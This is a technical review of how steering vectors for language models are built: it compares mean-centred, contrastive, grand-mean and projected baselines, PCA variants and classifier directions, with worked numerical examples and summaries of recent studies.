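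The score can also overstate how much the genre changes, because the word lists come from the same GPT-3.5 stories as the steering vectors. It rises whenever GPT-2 Small uses the vocabulary of those stories, even if the plot does not change genre. The five sample continuations steered from science fiction to sports contain swords, battles and deaths, but no sport. The top words of the sports vector in GPT-2 XL had likewise suggested drama more than sport.

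Steering towards fantasy worked more visibly. Given openings about basketball games, GPT-2 Small wrote about witches, enchanted kingdoms and immortal goddesses, though in rambling prose. Llama 2 7B was more fluent when continuing a story about a boy kicking a football. Without steering, the boy announced that he would become a professional player, while with the fantasy vector he found a magical fairy in the garden. This one example was not scored, but it suggests that some of the incoherence came from the small model, not the method.

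Jorgensen and colleagues describe genre as a case where subtracting an opposite is not possible. In these experiments, however, the genre they were steering away from was a natural baseline. They could have subtracted the average for sports stories from the average for fantasy stories to test whether the general mean was a better choice.

### Later comparisons leave out the raw average

No later study appears to have tested raw, mean-centred and contrastive vectors side by side. Researchers who compare steering methods now usually start from a difference of means, so the gain over the raw average is mainly of historical interest. It is a reason to subtract something, but it does not help in choosing whether to subtract the dataset mean or the activations for opposite examples.

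The closest later test is in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all larger and newer than GPT-J. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards many concepts, the researchers compared two baselines. One was the mean activation for a neutral set of texts without the concept. The other was the "grand mean", the average of the mean activations of all the concepts and the neutral set.

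Subtracting the grand mean worked better than using the neutral baseline in all three models. AxBench combines ratings for the concept, the instructions and fluency into a score from 0 to 2, so a vector cannot score well by producing gibberish. In Gemma-2-9B, the neutral-baseline vector scored 0.48, and the gains that Xenos and colleagues report imply a score of about 0.66 for the grand-mean vector.

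This result is evidence that centring also helps in newer models, but it does not show that subtracting a dataset mean works better than subtracting activations from texts that express the opposite concept. The neutral texts lack the concept without opposing it, so they are similar to the web texts in the original method. The grand mean is an average over texts about other concepts, so subtracting it is closer to subtracting the mean of several genres than the mean of ordinary text.

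Xenos and colleagues also tested what happens when the target texts share an irrelevant topic. For ten concepts, they drew about 90% of the examples from one group of related topics. The grand-mean vector's score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85. Subtracting the mean had left the topic direction in the vector. When they removed that direction, the score recovered to 0.583.

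## How does a mean-centred vector differ from a contrastive one, and which baseline should be subtracted?

Mean-centred and contrastive vectors are both made by subtracting a baseline average from the average activation of the target texts. They differ only in the baseline, which is a broad dataset for mean-centred vectors and a set of contrasting texts for contrastive ones. If the broad dataset includes the target texts, the two vectors can point in exactly the same direction. The subtraction keeps whatever separates the target texts from the baseline, so the ideal baseline texts would resemble the target texts in everything except the target property. Such texts are often unavailable, but an average over many related alternatives has worked well as a substitute in the few tests so far.

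### Why including the target texts changes only the length

Suppose a pool D consists of the target set T and the remaining texts R, and T supplies a share p of the activations. The mean of the pool is then a weighted average:

mean(D) = p mean(T) + (1 − p) mean(R)

Subtracting it from the target mean gives

mean(T) − mean(D) = (1 − p)(mean(T) − mean(R))

The last bracket is the contrastive vector with R as the baseline set. The factor 1 − p is between 0 and 1, so it shortens the vector without changing its direction. With two classes of equal size, the mean-centred vector is half the contrastive one. For example, if the target mean is (6, 2) and the baseline mean is (5, 1), the pool mean is (5.5, 1.5). The mean-centred vector is then (0.5, 0.5), and the contrastive vector is (1, 1). If the target is one of 171 classes of equal size, the factor is 170/171 and the two vectors are almost the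 same length.

Some researchers leave the target out of the average. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of eight emotions by subtracting the mean of the other seven. The result is 8/7 times the vector they would have got by subtracting the mean of all eight. The two versions give identical results if vectors are rescaled to a common length before steering, as Xenos and colleagues do. Without rescaling, the vector made with the mean of all eight is shorter, so it needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect.

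The identity holds only if the pool contains the same target activations. Jorgensen and colleagues took their fantasy stories from GPT-3.5 and their baseline from web pages, so their vector compares fantasy stories with web text, and rescaling it would not turn it into a comparison with other genres.

The weights also matter when there are more than two classes. A plain average over a pool gives the most weight to the class with the most texts, so a pool of mostly sports stories works much like a sports baseline. The grand mean that Xenos and colleagues subtract avoids this by weighting every class mean equally.

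### One fantasy vector with different baselines

A small example makes the effect of the baseline visible. Suppose activations have four perpendicular components, for the offset, storytelling, fantasy and sport, and the averages are:

- general text: (10, 0, 0, 0)
- fantasy stories: (10, 4, 3, 0)
- sports stories: (10, 4, 0, 3)
- stories of no particular genre: (10, 4, 0, 0)

Each baseline then gives a different fantasy vector. The third column below shows how closely each one aligns with the pure fantasy direction, (0, 0, 1, 0).

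| Baseline | Fantasy vector | Cosine with fantasy | Texts needed besides fantasy stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10, 4, 3, 0) | 0.27 | None |
| General text | (0, 4, 3, 0) | 0.60 | Any broad sample |
| Mean of fantasy and sports | (0, 0, 1.5, −1.5) | 0.71 | Sports stories |
| Sports stories | (0, 0, 3, −3) | 0.71 | Sports stories |
| Stories of no particular genre | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 1.00 | Stories that match in everything but fantasy |

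Subtracting general text removes the offset but leaves the storytelling component, which is larger than the fantasy component. The leftover storytelling component may do little harm when the model is already writing a story. But if the task is to write a business email, the vector would push the model towards storytelling at least as much as towards fantasy.

Subtracting the mean of the two genres removes storytelling, because both contain the same amount of it, but it also makes the vector push away from sport. Subtracting the sports stories alone gives the same direction at twice the length, as the identity predicts. The push away from sport is useful for changing the genre when the prompt is about a football match. For other prompts, half of the vector's squared length acts against a topic that isn't there.

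A larger pool weakens this side effect. If k genres each have their own perpendicular component of equal strength, subtracting their grand mean gives a vector whose cosine with the target genre's own direction is

√((k − 1) / k)

This is 0.71 for two genres, 0.91 for six, 0.95 for ten and 0.997 for 171. Most of the improvement comes from the first few additional genres.

The formula does not account for overlap between genres. If half the genres in the pool involve invented worlds, the grand mean contains half of the invented-world component, and subtracting the mean removes that half from the fantasy vector. The more closely related the pool's genres are to fantasy, the more of their shared features the subtraction removes, leaving what distinguishes fantasy from them.

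### Removing the offset, isolating a feature and adding an opposite

ojorgensen proposed in 2023 that the subtraction in "Love" minus "Hate" does more than one job, and that researchers should separate these jobs. The post describes three.

- **Removing the offset.** Mean-centring does this job alone.
- **Isolating a feature.** The average for sports stories is sport + story + offset. Subtracting the average for stories of various genres, which is roughly story + offset, leaves sport.
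- **Adding an opposite.** With "Love" as love + offset and "Hate" as hate + offset, the difference is love − hate. The vector adds love and also takes hate away.

The third effect depends on how the model represents the two concepts. If love and hate are separate directions, subtracting hate makes the vector also steer away from hate. If they are opposite ends of one direction, hate is −love, so love − hate is 2 × love, and subtracting hate makes the vector no less precise. The doubled difference should also make the vector less sensitive to noise in the examples.

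The post illustrates each job with one steered text. Adding the average activation for Shakespearean text minus the dataset mean turned GPT-2 Small's continuation of a sentence about a goose egg into archaic verse. A fantasy-minus-sports vector changed a story about a son kicking a football into one about a magical creature. The post describes its vector for isolating a feature as science fiction minus stories in general, but the formula beside the sample subtracts sports stories. If that formula is right, the vector also pushes away from sport, so the example doesn't separate the second job from the third. ojorgensen describes the evidence as anecdotal and had not yet run a systematic experiment.

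Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, distinguish bipolar from unipolar contrasts, both of which give contrastive vectors. A bipolar contrast compares opposite values, such as "This film is wonderful" and "This film is awful". A unipolar contrast compares the presence of a property with its absence, such as "This film is wonderful" and "This film lasts two hours". Subtracting a general dataset mean works much like a unipolar contrast, except that the dataset's texts are not matched to the target texts.

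A bipolar vector contains little of the general difference between opinions and facts, because "wonderful" and "awful" both express an opinion. A unipolar vector keeps that difference, just as the fantasy vector computed against general text keeps the storytelling component.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested bipolar and unipolar vectors on sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They added each vector to the activations of new sentences and used a classifier to measure the shift towards the target side. The bipolar vector raised the standardised score by an average of 0.294 and the unipolar vector by 0.055. This gap is weak evidence about steering in general, because the classifier had learned to separate the two opposite sides, which is the same difference that a bipolar vector captures. The unipolar vector might have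 scored higher with a classifier for opinion versus fact.

The scores also come from edited activations, not generated text. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues generated text, adding a difference of means made the target side noticeably stronger than in the unsteered response only 13.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a plain instruction in the prompt.

### Using the whole dataset as the baseline for reasoning behaviours

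Like literary genres, some behaviours have no obvious opposite. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes abandon an approach and try another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) call this backtracking in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. It would be hard to write a passage that is the opposite of backtracking but otherwise the same, so they subtracted the mean over the whole dataset. They describe this as a common heuristic when matched counterexamples are unavailable.

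They built the vectors as follows.

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial reasoning and probability.
2. Three small models, which DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, produced a chain of thought for each task.
3. GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each behaviour.
4. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations in the labelled passages and at the token just before each one, where the model switches into the behaviour.
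5. They subtracted the overall mean and scaled the result to the length of the mean activation.

They identified six behaviours but steered only four: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding outside knowledge. They left out the opening restatement of the task because it happens only once, and deduction because every language model relies on it.

On 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. The results were broadly consistent across models.

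This baseline is closer to the target than web text would be, because the overall mean comes from the same chains of thought. Subtracting it removes both the offset and most of what is typical of reasoning about puzzles. By the identity, the resulting vector contrasts backtracking with the other things the model does while reasoning. The approach needs no second set of texts, only labels on text the model has already written.

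But the labelled passages can differ from the rest in more than their function. If a model usually backtracks late in its reasoning and begins with the same few words, the vector will partly reflect that position and wording. Venhoff and colleagues excluded early layers whose vectors mostly reflected particular tokens, which should reduce the influence of wording. The experiment shows that subtracting the whole-dataset mean works, but they didn't test whether another baseline would work better.

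### Subtracting the mean over 171 emotions

Some emotions have obvious opposites, such as happy and sad, but many don't. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the average of all the emotions. Hollowell (2026) describes the method in detail and repeats it on Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

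Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in total. For each story, the method averages the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. It then averages these results over the stories for each emotion and subtracts the mean over all 171 emotions.

Every topic occurs equally often with every emotion, so subtracting the mean cancels the topics, just as the questions cancel in contrastive activation addition. It also removes whatever all emotional stories have in common. The resulting joy vector is suited to making a text more joyful than other emotional texts, but it contains little that would make a flat text more emotional in general. Subtracting a neutral baseline instead would keep that shared emotional component.

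The grand mean depends on which emotions are on the list. When Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten families, 29 of the 171 emotions fell into a family of fear and feeling overwhelmed. The grand mean therefore contains about a sixth of any component that those 29 share, and subtracting it removes that much of the component from the vector for "afraid". The subtraction removes what all the emotions share but not what only two near-synonyms share, so the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" still have a cosine similarity of 0.987.

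Hollowell found nearly the same overall structure in Gemma as Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. The direction of greatest variation among the 171 vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.72 compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second direction correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal, or how activated a person feels, but this result depended on the layer and on using the full set of emotions. The replication didn't test steering, so it is stronger evidence that the vectors describe the model's representations than that they can be used to control the model.

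Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, steered models with a smaller version of the method, using only six emotions and subtracting their mean. They added the vectors while the models processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, the log-probability of the matching emotion rose by 4.96 and that of the other five fell by an average of 1.43. Subtracting the mean of six emotions should make each vector push slightly away from the other five, but the fall is not clear evidence of this, because making one answer more likely always lowers the probabilities of competing answers.

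Xing and colleagues also found that the source of the examples affected the arrangement of the six emotion vectors more than the model did. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the median was 0.99 between different models using the same source of texts or images, and 0.90 between different sources in the same model. With one collection of face photographs, disgust was closer to happiness than with the others. Subtracting the mean cannot correct this type of difference, because it comes from the examples of one emotion rather than the whole pool.

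### Projecting out the directions of neutral text

Subtraction only removes differences that the baseline average contains. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they added a second step. They ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, used PCA to find the directions along which those activations varied most, and kept enough directions to explain 50% of the variance. If the columns of U are these directions, the cleaned vector is

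v′ = v − UUᵀv

The second term is the part of v that lies along the neutral directions. In the four-component example, the fantasy vector computed against general text is (0, 4, 3, 0). If the neutral texts include both stories and reports, their activations vary along the storytelling direction. Projecting that direction out leaves (0, 0, 3, 0), which contains only the fantasy component. This gives the same result as a matched baseline without requiring one.

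The method can also remove too much. If the neutral texts varied along (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), a direction that mixes storytelling and fantasy, the projection would delete the entire vector. The method relies on the neutral texts varying only in ways unrelated to the target.

In Gemma 2 27B, removing the neutral directions took away 18% of the variance in Hollowell's emotion vectors, so most of their content lay outside those directions. In ordinary text, at least 52% of the cleaned vectors responded most strongly to a token with no conceptual content of its own. This may not be contamination, because models are known to store a passage's sentiment at positions such as punctuation marks.

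Several research groups have adopted the 50% rule, but few have tested it against uncleaned vectors. Khan and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Cleaning the vectors improved emotion recognition and brought the difference between the pleasant and unpleasant emotion vectors closer to the models' direction for positive and negative sentiment. Cleaning did not consistently help a classifier that predicted sentiment from the emotion scores.

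Khan and colleagues also steered the models on a task of classifying texts as positive or negative. The uncleaned direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions shifted the answers less than the strongest of 50 random directions, and the cleaned one shifted them more. This favours cleaning, but they chose the layer for each model using only the cleaned vectors, which gave those vectors an advantage. They warn that cleaning may discard useful information about sentiment.

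Evidence from other studies is weaker. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) applies emotion vectors to simulated legal conversations. After cleaning, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 expected by chance. This shows that the cleaned vectors work, but not that cleaning improved them.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) uses the emotional examples themselves to find the directions to remove, so it needs no neutral texts. It applies PCA to the centred shifts between activations and projects out the strongest components, assuming that these reflect the writing task. If emotion is one of the strongest sources of variation, this also removes part of the emotion signal.

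Projecting out neutral directions does not replace subtracting the mean. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the emotion study on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones. They describe projecting the neutral directions out of each emotion's raw average without first subtracting a grand mean. PCA normally centres its data, so the neutral directions it finds capture how neutral texts differ from each other and can miss the offset they all share. The resulting emotion vectors may therefore still contain much of that offset.

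This would not affect their main result, a correlation of up to 0.83 between the first direction of variation and human ratings of pleasantness, because their PCA centres the emotion vectors anyway. It would matter if the vectors were used for steering, which van der Ben and colleagues leave to future work. They also found that the correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma and only 0.21 with stories by Apertus, whichever model processed them.

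### Angry vectors that make speech sound happy

Subtracting a neutral baseline leaves the vector with every difference between neutral text and the target's whole category, and these differences can overwhelm what is specific to the target. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, found a clear example in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli computed a vector for each of four emotions from 800 recordings, subtracting the average for neutral speech, and measured the result with an emotion classifier.

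Steering with the angry vector made the speech sound happy more often than angry, with average probabilities of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. The surprise vector had the same problem. The vectors for angry, happy and surprised speech were similar to one another. The angry vectors from two groups of speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between an angry vector from one group and a surprise vector from the other. The sad vector was distinct and worked well.

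Moshi's activations did differ between the three emotions. Using activations from one of the steered layers, a classifier distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech with about 66% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. But subtracting neutral speech mostly captured what the three emotions share, which may be something like excitement.

Kuli then removed some or all of the shared direction from each vector and rescaled the rest to the same length. The table gives the probability that the steered speech had the requested emotion.

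| Vector | Shared direction kept in full | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happy | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Sad | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the shared direction made anger the strongest emotion for the angry vector, but removing all of it destroyed the effect. The fantasy example suggests a reason. Projecting out the shared direction of (0, 4, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 3) leaves (0, 0, 1.5, −1.5) for fantasy and its opposite for sport, as subtracting the mean of the two genres does. In Moshi, complete removal similarly changed the cosine between the angry and happy vectors from 0.69 to −0.56. If anger is partly excitement, a vector that contains only the difference between anger and other excited emotions lacks part of what makes speech angry.

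This suggests that the purest vector is not always the best choice. But the evidence comes from one compressed speech model and one automatic classifier, and Moshi's limited ability to produce emotional speech may explain part of the failure, especially for surprise.

### Vectors for rival ethical theories

The same problem can go unnoticed in text because researchers usually compare steered output only with unsteered output or with output steered by random vectors. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, instead compared vectors for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with vectors for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A vector that controls the framework should raise the score for its own theory more than the rival vector does.

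Xu and Sun posed moral dilemmas to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They presented each dilemma once with an instruction to apply one of the ethical frameworks and once with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They recorded the activation at the end of each prompt and averaged the differences between the two versions. The dilemma was the same in both prompts, so its content cancelled out. But the first instruction differed from the neutral one in two ways, by asking for an ethical framework at all and by naming a particular one.

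Two vectors can always be split into a shared and a specific component:

v_K = s + d, v_U = s − d

v_K is the Kantian vector, v_U is the utilitarian vector, s is their average and d is half their difference. The specific component d accounted for only 5–8% of the squared length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between v_K and v_U if they are equally long. The shared component s resembled the vector for an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework, and the vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it.

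The behaviour matched this geometry. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how far each response applied each theory. Naming a theory in the prompt separated the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point. Xu and Sun had set 1/12 of a point as the smallest useful effect, and in the main experiment no vector's advantage over its rival reached that threshold in any configuration. At the lower of two strengths, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs of vectors produced identical responses.

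Subtracting the mean of the two vectors would solve the geometric problem, since (s + d) − s = d. Xu and Sun also tested this vector, which is the contrastive direction between the theories. At its natural length, it had only about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random direction. At larger coefficients, it reached between a quarter and four-tenths of that effect before response quality suffered, while random directions reached at most an eighth. A better baseline therefore made the vector specific, but a single vector still could not reproduce most of an instruction's effect.

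This failure does not always occur. Xu and Sun also computed vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone against a neutral instruction. These had much less in common, and each moved the text towards its own tone. A neutral baseline may be good enough when the target differs strongly from its rivals. One can check this in advance, without generating any text, by comparing the vectors for a few rivals.

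The evidence on ethics comes from 32 held-out dilemmas, 24 of which Xu and Sun used only to repeat the main test. They relied mainly on one model as the judge. A second judge agreed with it only weakly on the Kantian score but led to the same overall conclusions. The identical responses are the most robust evidence because they don't depend on a judge.

### Using other concepts to filter out confounds

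Subtracting the grand mean removes what the target shares with the average of the other concepts, but it can't correct for an unusual mix of topics in the target set. Xenos and colleagues developed contrastive covariance steering to address this problem. It uses the other concepts both to compute the grand mean and to find directions the vector should avoid.

1. Subtract the grand mean from every activation.
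2. For each concept, measure how far its centred activations extend in every direction.
3. From the target's measurements, subtract the average for the other concepts, multiplied by a weight.
4. Keep the directions with the largest remaining values, 32 of them in the default setting.
5. Project the difference between the target mean and the grand mean onto these directions.

A topic such as sport may separate the target texts from the grand mean. If the texts for other concepts also vary in how much they involve sport, the third step gives the sport direction a low value, and the method drops it without anyone having to specify the topic.

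Xenos and colleagues applied the filter, without using topic labels, to the same topic-skewed texts that had lowered the grand-mean vector's score to 0.306. The score rose to 0.543, close to the score from deleting the topic direction by hand, and the vector's cosine similarity with that direction fell to 0.07.

On the full AxBench test, the filter raised the score of a vector with a neutral baseline by 0.28 to 0.36 points, depending on the model. It raised the score of the grand-mean vector by only 0.17 to 0.19 points, probably because subtracting the grand mean had already removed some of the same confounds. Using the filter and the grand mean together gave the best results in all three models.

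The method needs a moderate amount of extra data. In a test on 20 concepts, adding texts for five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. The average score was 0.811 with ten other concepts and 0.814 with 20, and it fell with 50. The first few additional genres also help most in the fantasy example, although this experiment changed the filter as well as the grand mean. The method also needs enough texts per concept to estimate how the activations vary, whereas a mean can be usable with fewer.

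## What directions do PCA and classifiers find, and why can they steer worse?

PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, and a classifier finds the direction that best separates target from baseline activations. Either can differ from the direction in which the target property shifts an activation. Adding the unscaled difference of means to the average baseline activation gives the average target activation. A PCA or classifier direction from the same texts may also change features unrelated to the target, or barely change the target.

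### Five calculations called PCA

Researchers use the name PCA for at least five calculations that apply the same algorithm to different inputs. Suppose N pairs of texts give target activations hᵢ⁺, baseline activations hᵢ⁻ and differences dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻.

| Input to PCA | Direction it returns | Does the mean difference count? |
|---|---|---|
| Target activations | The main way in which target texts differ from each other | No |
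| Target and baseline activations together | The main way in which all the texts differ | Yes, but it competes with every other source of variation |
| Paired differences | The main way in which the differences disagree | No |
| Paired differences with random signs | The direction along which the differences extend furthest from zero | Yes |
| Both activations of each pair, minus their midpoint | The same direction as with random signs | Yes |

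Fantasy stories have fantasy in common, so PCA on their activations alone finds whatever else varies, such as the balance of dialogue and description. A few directions may also dominate the activations for all text at a layer, as Holmström and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. PCA on ordinary activations at such a layer would probably return much the same direction for every target.

Im and Li also tested PCA on the target and baseline activations together. Let δ be the difference of means, mean(T) − mean(B), and let W be the covariance within the two sets, a matrix that records how much activations vary in each direction around their own set's mean. With sets of equal size,

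pooled covariance = W + ¼ δδᵀ

If the two means are 4 units apart, the target property adds a variance of 4 along δ. A topic that varies within both sets with a standard deviation of 3 adds a variance of 9, so PCA returns the topic's direction.

When Zou and colleagues pair their texts at random, PCA still finds the concept only if it is the largest source of variation. The difference between two randomly chosen activations has a mean of zero and twice the covariance of a single activation. PCA therefore finds the same direction as it would in the pooled activations, apart from the effect of rescaling the differences to a common length. The template containing "the amount of fantasy" helps because it can make the concept the largest source of variation.

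The remaining three calculations use labelled pairs. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each paired difference by +1 or −1 at random before running PCA. The EasySteer software of Xu and colleagues offers PCA on the plain paired differences as "Diff PCA" and the midpoint version as "Center PCA".

### How centring discards the mean difference

PCA normally subtracts the mean of its input before finding a direction, which removes the offset from ordinary activations. When the inputs are paired differences, however, their mean is the contrastive vector, so PCA subtracts that vector.

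The following identity shows what is lost:

(1/N) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = C + d̄d̄ᵀ

The left side is the second moment, which measures how far the differences extend from zero in each direction. On the right, d̄ is the mean difference and C is the covariance, which measures how far the differences spread around d̄. Ordinary PCA finds the top direction of C. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences brings their mean close to zero but leaves each product dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. PCA then finds the top direction of the whole right side, including d̄d̄ᵀ.

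Suppose four pairs give these differences:

(4, 2), (4, −2), (2, 2), (2, −2)

All four are positive in the first coordinate, while the second coordinate is positive in two pairs and negative in the other two. The mean difference is (3, 0), and the variances are 1 and 4. Ordinary PCA compares 1 with 4 and returns the second axis, on which the pairs disagree completely. Now reverse the signs of two differences:

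(4, 2), (−4, 2), (−2, −2), (2, −2)

The mean is now (0, 0) and the variances are 10 and 4, because the previous mean adds 3² = 9 to the variance along the first axis. PCA returns the first axis, which is also the direction of the difference of means.

Random signs do not guarantee this result. If the second coordinates were 4 and −4 instead of 2 and −2, the variance along the second axis would be 16. The second moments along the two axes would then be 10 and 16, so both versions of PCA would return the second axis. In this example, PCA with random signs finds the mean difference only if the variance along the second axis is below 10. The difference of means is (3, 0) in every case.

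Centring each pair on its midpoint has the same effect as giving the differences random signs, except that the mean is exactly zero rather than zero on average. Subtracting the midpoint turns the two activations into dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, so every difference enters once with each sign. With random signs, all the signs in a sample of five pairs agree in one draw out of 16, and the calculation is then the same as ordinary PCA on the paired differences.

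Im and Li's theoretical objection to PCA holds for ordinary PCA, but not when the differences are given random signs. They consider an ideal dataset in which every target activation equals its partner plus the same vector v\*. The difference of means recovers v\* exactly, while ordinary PCA has no direction to return because the differences do not vary. Random signs turn the differences into copies of v\* and −v\*, which vary only along v\*, so PCA recovers the direction perfectly.

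Im and Li also found the problem in real activations. When they plotted Llama 2 7B Chat's activations on questions about corrigibility, the target and baseline answers differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector. One possible cause is the answer letter. If c is the effect of the behaviour and a is the difference between activations on "A" and "B", each paired difference is roughly c + a when the target answer is "A" and c − a when it is "B". If the letters are balanced, the mean is c but all the variation lies along a, so ordinary PCA would return the letter direction. Giving the differences random signs would help only if c were longer than a, assuming the two are perpendicular. Im and Li attribute the result to a mismatch between the direction of largest variation and the behaviour, but they don't name the letter as the source.

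PCA is also sensitive to a few unusually long differences because it squares their lengths. One difference of length 10 contributes 100 to the second moment, more than the 90 from ten differences of length 3 combined. In the average, it contributes only a third as much as those ten combined. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the differences to a common length.

PCA can still be useful. When the concept accounts for most of the variation, PCA and the difference of means point in nearly the same direction. In a truthfulness test by Xu and colleagues, PCA beat the difference of means on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

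### Choosing between a component and its opposite

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If v is the top component of C, then Cv = λv, where λ is the variance along v. It follows that C(−v) = λ(−v), so two software packages can return opposite vectors from the same data.

To fix the sign, Xu and colleagues project the target and baseline activations onto v and reverse v if the baseline average is larger. Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign that makes the projections correlate positively with the labels. Both rules give v the sign for which

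v · δ > 0

PCA thus relies on the difference of means to determine which way to steer. If v is almost perpendicular to δ, their dot product is close to zero and sampling noise can determine its sign. In the example with four pairs, ordinary PCA returns (0, 1) and the difference of means is (3, 0), so their dot product is zero and the rule gives no sign.

### How a classifier uses features that the target does not change

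Classifiers use labels from the start, so they avoid this confusion between variance and the target. They have a different weakness, which is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA looks for the direction that gives the largest gap between the two means relative to the spread within each set. The solution, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares with the difference of means, is

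θ = W⁻¹δ

where W⁻¹ is the inverse of the within-set covariance.

Suppose that fantasy raises the first coordinate of an activation by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so δ = (2, 0). Within each set, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because long sentences raise both. The inverse covariance gives

W⁻¹δ = (1 / 0.19) × (2, −1.8)

which points along (1, −0.9). Its cosine with the difference of means is 1 / √1.81, or about 0.74.

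The classifier gives the second coordinate a large negative weight even though fantasy does not affect that coordinate. The second coordinate measures sentence length, which also adds noise to the first, so subtracting the second coordinate cancels much of that noise. If the activations in each set are normally distributed, this makes the classifier much more accurate.

| Direction | Gap between the means | Standard deviation within a set | Correctly classified |
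|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| LDA, (1, −0.9) | 2 | 0.44 | 99% |

Adding the difference of means to the average baseline activation, (0, 0), gives the average fantasy activation, (2, 0). Raising the first coordinate by the same amount along the LDA direction means adding (2, −1.8). The fantasy component is then right, but the second coordinate is 1.8 too low. Among fantasy activations with a first coordinate of 2, the second coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The steered activation is therefore about four standard deviations from that mean, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

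### Reading a concept and writing it

Detecting a concept and producing it are different tasks. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained the difference for recordings of brain activity in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (2014). A decoder can give a large weight to a sensor that picks up none of the signal of interest, because the sensor measures noise the decoder needs to subtract. The weights show how to extract the signal from the recordings, but not how the signal affects each sensor.

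The same distinction applies to Jorgensen and colleagues' model of an activation, h = sf + b + n. To write the concept into an activation, one should add its direction f. To read its strength s, one should use a vector w that responds to f and cancels as much of the noise n as possible. Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying the reading vector by the covariance of the data recovers the writing direction, up to its length. The LDA example confirms this:

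W(1, −0.9) = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

The result points in the same direction as the difference of means, which estimates f when the two sets differ only in the concept.

Reading and writing require the same direction if Wδ is a multiple of δ. This holds when the noise has the same variance in every direction. It also holds when the concept affects only one coordinate and the noise in that coordinate is uncorrelated with the noise in the others. In the example, LDA would return (1, 0) if the correlation were 0 instead of 0.9, even if the second coordinate varied far more than the first.

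A classifier has many more ways to cancel noise in a model with thousands of coordinates than in this two-coordinate example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares directions on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the target and baseline activations overlapped along the difference of means but separated fully along the LDA direction. Across the datasets, separation along one direction did not correlate significantly with separation along the other. This fits the idea that a behaviour can be readable from a model's activations even when adding the difference of means does not reliably produce it.

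However, the full separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured on the same 1,000 activations per dataset that the classifiers were trained on. Each activation in this model has 4,096 coordinates, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels. The steering experiments in the thesis used only the difference of means, so they do not show whether the LDA direction would have worked better or worse.

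### Why logistic regression starts from the difference of means

The classifier directions in steering experiments usually come from logistic regression instead of LDA. Logistic regression has no formula for its final weights θ and adjusts them step by step. Im and Li prove that when θ starts at zero and the two sets are equally large, the first step gives

θ = (η/4) (mean(T) − mean(B))

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With zero weights, the classifier assigns a probability of one half to every activation, so its error has the same size everywhere. Each target activation then pulls θ towards itself and each baseline activation pushes it away with equal force, which yields a difference of means.

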